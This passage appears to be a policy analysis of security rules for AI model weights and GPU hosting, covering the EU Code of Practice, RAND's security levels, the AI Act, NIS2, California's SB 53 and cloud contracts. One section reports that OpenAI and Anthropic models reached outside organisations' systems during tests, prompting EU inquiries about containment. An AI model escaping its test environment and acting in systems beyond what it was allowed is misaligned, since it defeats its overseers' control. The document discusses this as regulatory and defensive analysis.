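- install software updates regularly

Some of these measures address attacks that researchers have demonstrated. For example, an inspection could find an interposer on a memory module. But the appendix sets no deadline for patches and does not mention ECC or GPU sharing. The Code also allows weights to be decrypted in GPU memory, from which GPUBreach copied them. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim if it justifies the change in a report to the AI Office.

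The Code also suggests limiting how fast data can leave through any interface with access to the weights. At 1 megabyte per second, an intruder would need about nine days to copy the 810 gigabytes of weights in a 405-billion-parameter model. At 10 kilobytes per second, it would take more than two and a half years. But the limit only works if it runs on equipment that the intruder doesn't control.

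The Code has much less on tampering than on theft. Its only listed measure against sabotage of a model's training or use is to check the training data, which would not reveal a changed weight in GPU memory. The security commitment also exempts any model less capable than one the public can download, and it ends once a developer publishes the weights. It therefore does not protect a hospital that runs an open-weight model on a rented GPU.

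Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of its weights, within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline is two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Signatories must also submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### RAND's five security levels

The Code leaves each signatory to define which attackers it intends to withstand, but sets a minimum. It takes that minimum almost word for word from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND. The report describes five kinds of attacker and a security level (SL) meant to stop each one.

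| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Approximate scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
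| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND thought companies could not reach SL5 with existing technology and would need help from governments. Its recommendations included protecting weights in use with confidential computing, keeping copies on a few closely monitored systems, and limiting who has access.

The Code's minimum corresponds to SL3. Signatories must consider insiders, as well as outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the target. The list does not include states, but signatories must add any other attackers they expect. METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a sample framework from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also requires at least SL3, and more for models that pose greater risks. Google DeepMind used RAND's levels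 in its own framework in 2025. Anthropic has a separate scale and deployed Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the third level, ASL-3, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

An attacker's budget is a poor guide to which hardware attacks a security level should stop. The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, the limit for an SL1 attacker, but using it took expertise and physical access to the server. Published research such as GPUThor also makes attacks easier to repeat, so a company's protection can fall below its intended level even if its own systems don't change.

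Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has reached the level it claims. Signatories explain their security measures to the AI Office but publish only a summary. If a company's own expertise is inadequate, the Code calls for independent reviews, but only as appropriate to the risk.

### The Commission's inquiry and the research exemption

The first dispute over enforcing these duties is about containment. In October 2026 the AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office considered them insufficient. The questions cover security, outside evaluation, how the companies monitor the use of their models, and whether the models run in environments they can't break out of. The last is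 largely a question about infrastructure, since a misconfigured network connection contributed to Anthropic's incidents.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

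Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, quoted in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Another article excludes research and testing before release, except testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case argue that these exclusions put the incidents beyond its reach. The exception for real-world testing may not help the Commission, because it seems to concern deliberate trials, and Anthropic's models reached real systems by mistake.

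People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The text gives this view some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and the Code applies along "the entire model lifecycle". But the definition still excludes a model that has never been on the market.

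The exemption for work "before" release is hard to apply to a model that was already on sale when it was tested, so much may depend on when each model went on sale. If the companies' reading prevails for unreleased models, Article 55 would not protect a new model's weights or servers in the months before launch, when only its developer has a copy.

### General security law in the EU

Other EU laws apply whether or not a machine runs AI. The NIS2 directive, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024, covers medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors, including cloud providers, data centres and hospitals. These organisations must manage risks to their computers and networks, including risks from suppliers. More detailed rules require cloud and data-centre companies to install security patches within a reasonable time.

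After a significant incident, an organisation must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally deliver a final report within a month. National authorities can inspect organisations and fine them. Under NIS2, a GPU cloud therefore has a legal duty to secure its hosts, and the hospital has a duty to ask about their security. But the directive doesn't mention GPUs, so a regulator would have to decide whether security is adequate when unrelated customers share a GPU with error correction (ECC) turned off.

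The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products, so it applies directly to manufacturers such as NVIDIA. Most of it takes effect on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to design products securely and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Under the Act as adopted, manufacturers have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it since 11 September 2026. If the attackers at NHN Cloud used a driver flaw that NVIDIA didn't know about, this duty would probably apply once NVIDIA learned of it.

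The Act lists hypervisors among the more critical products, so an outside body will normally have to assess them. GPU drivers are not on that list, so NVIDIA can assess its own. Free software that nobody supplies commercially is largely exempt, and this may include some inference servers.

### American laws and voluntary guidance

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that make the most powerful models and have annual revenues above $500 million (BillTrack50). They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must explain how the developer secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

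Developers choose their own measures, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that they may redact the framework to protect cybersecurity. Redaction is reasonable because a full description would help a thief, but the public may learn little as a result. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. The law also requires reports of critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury.

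In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers New York's RAISE Act to California's SB 53 because the version New York's legislature passed required reasonable cybersecurity protections. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

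NIST's guidance on AI is voluntary and spread over several documents. Its 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning mainly covers poisoned data, misleading inputs, privacy attacks and misuse. A 2024 NIST guide to developing generative AI recommends protecting weights from unauthorised access and modification. For the underlying hardware, NIST relies on its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which US federal agencies must use. In 2025 NIST began work on AI "overlays", which adapt that catalogue to AI systems.

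The UK government also has a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which was meant to form the basis of an international standard through ETSI, a European standards body.

| Instrument | Layer | Who must comply | Main duty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | The AI system, with infrastructure only in a recital | Providers of high-risk systems | Resist attacks and faults | The provider or an outside assessor, and national authorities, from December 2027 |
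| AI Act, Article 55 | The model and its physical infrastructure | Providers of the most capable models | Adequate cybersecurity | The AI Office |
| Code of Practice | Unreleased weights, servers and buildings | Companies that sign | Listed measures or equivalents | The AI Office, with some outside reviews |
| NIS2 | Computers and networks | Clouds, data centres, hospitals and others | Manage risks and report incidents | National authorities |
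| Cyber Resilience Act | Hardware and software products | Manufacturers | Secure design, updates and reports | Manufacturers, some outside assessors and national authorities |
| SB 53 | Unreleased weights | Large developers | Publish security practices and follow them | The attorney general can sue |
| RAISE Act | Close to SB 53 | Large developers | Close to SB 53 | State authorities, from January 2027 |
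| NIST's AI guidance | All layers, across several documents | Nobody, though federal agencies must use the general controls | Recommended measures | Nobody, outside federal agencies |
| UK code | The AI system and its suppliers | Nobody | Recommended measures | Nobody |

### What the cloud contract settles

A law may oblige a cloud provider to patch its hosts, but the contract determines what a particular customer can find out and enforce. The contract should first settle who maintains which software, especially the host's GPU driver, which a customer who shares the host can't update. If it promises only "secure infrastructure", each side may think the other is responsible. It could instead state who maintains the driver, the hypervisor, the Virtual GPU Manager, the Container Toolkit and the firmware.

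Customers that rent GPUs or buy AI services can also ask for evidence. The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* requires an organisation that chooses an outside provider to carry out a due diligence assessment. EU data-protection law goes further by requiring a company that processes personal data for someone else to supply the information needed to show compliance and to allow audits, including inspections. Large cloud providers usually offer reports from independent auditors instead of letting each customer inspect the data centre. These reports can show that a provider has a patching process and follows it, but they rarely show whether ECC is turned on for a particular card.

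Under the amended Article 25 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools, services or components will have to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The European Union also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. A rented GPU could count as a service "used or integrated" in the system, but the article doesn't mention hosting, so a cloud company might dispute this. The duty starts on the same dates as Article 15.

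Several companies may have to report the same breach. Under EU data-protection law, a cloud provider that processes a hospital's data must tell the hospital without undue delay. The hospital then normally has 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority. US health-privacy law gives a hospital's contractor up to 60 days to tell the hospital, so the Kansas Health Institute's template shortens that deadline to 24 hours.

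Delays in reporting a breach add up along the supply chain. Suppose a hospital buys its chatbot from a vendor that rents GPUs from a cloud provider, and each contract allows 72 hours to pass on news of a breach. The hospital might not hear until six days after the cloud provider discovered the breach. If both contracts allowed 24 hours, the delay could still be two days.

A customer that calls a model through an API has no contract with the company that owns the GPU, so it can only ask the model's provider to pass these requirements on.

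### Whether AI rules should extend to hardware

Lawmakers could write hardware requirements into AI rules, as the Code of Practice does, or leave hardware to general security law and have AI policies refer to it, an approach the Digital Omnibus moves towards. Once Article 15 applies, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A recital limits this to the requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers.

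One argument for relying on general law is that it reaches the companies able to fix the problem. Hospitals and most AI developers can't repair NVIDIA's driver. A driver flaw is also the same whether the GPU runs a chatbot or a weather forecast, so separate AI rules could impose two sets of paperwork for one repair. Detailed rules can also go out of date. A law that had adopted NVIDIA's July 2025 advice would have treated ECC as a sufficient defence against Rowhammer, which GPUThor disproved a year later.

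Supporters of AI-specific rules can reply that such rules can be made easy to update. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to be able to set formal standards and hold companies to them, and criticises SB 53 for being hard to update. General law can also fail to cover how an operator uses a product. A cloud provider could buy a GPU that passed every check under the Cyber Resilience Act, then switch off ECC and share the card between unrelated customers. NIS2 covers the provider's conduct, but only in general terms.

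The case for special rules is strongest for the weights of the most capable models. If someone stole such a model and used it to plan attacks, much of the harm would fall on people other than its owner, so a developer that considered only its own losses would spend too little on security. NIS2's reporting rules were written mainly with disruption, financial loss and customers' data in mind.

The case is weaker for users' prompts and records. Data-protection law already makes the hospital and its suppliers responsible for keeping them secure, whatever hardware they use. The hospital needs an AI policy that refers to specific facts about the machines, and someone who knows how to check them. Referring only to "applicable security standards" would repeat the present problem, because the standards let the operator choose the settings that matter.

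### Requirements that a customer could check

An AI policy can ask for facts about a machine without explaining how the attacks work. The table lists five candidates.

| Requirement | How to check it | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC is on | Read the GPU's status, or ask for a dated record from the provider | About 6% of memory on GDDR6 cards, and 3–10% of speed in tests | GPUThor got past it on one card |
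| No stranger shares the GPU | Name the sharing mode in the contract | The customer pays for capacity it may not use | Other tenants may still share the host or network |
| The provider installs critical patches by a deadline | Compare version numbers and dates with NVIDIA's bulletins | Interrupted work and retesting | No help against flaws without a patch |
| The machine passes attestation before it receives keys | Check the reports from both the processor and the GPU | Up to about 3% of throughput for well-configured models, and 10–13% for training | An operator with physical access may be able to forge a report |
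| The provider reports a breach within 24 hours | Compare the times in the provider's incident record | Staff on call, and some false alarms | A provider can't report what it hasn't noticed |

The patch deadline should be a specific number of days. An operator that took 30 days to install each of NVIDIA's four driver updates between October 2025 and September 2026 would have run a driver with published flaws for 120 days of that year. A seven-day deadline would have cut that to 28 days. Seven days may be unrealistic during a long training run, but a provider that lets strangers run containers has much less excuse for waiting. Even seven days would have been too slow for NVIDIAScape, because a working demonstration appeared two days after the bulletin.

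A customer can verify some of these facts better than others. If its virtual machine has a GPU to itself, it can usually read the ECC setting and driver version directly, but it usually can't tell whether another customer is using the same physical server. Attestation would give stronger evidence of what software was loaded at start-up than the provider's word, but an attestation report doesn't normally list the other tenants or show that the provider will install the next patch.

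The requirements also overlap less than they seem to. ECC makes Rowhammer harder but doesn't protect against driver flaws, and patching the driver promptly doesn't fix weak memory cells. Exclusive use of a GPU removes co-tenants from the card, whichever weakness they might exploit, so a hospital that can afford only one change would probably gain most from that. A school that buys a tutoring product through an API can't make that change itself, but it can ask the supplier which GPU sharing mode it uses and how soon it would report a breach, and put the answers in the contract.
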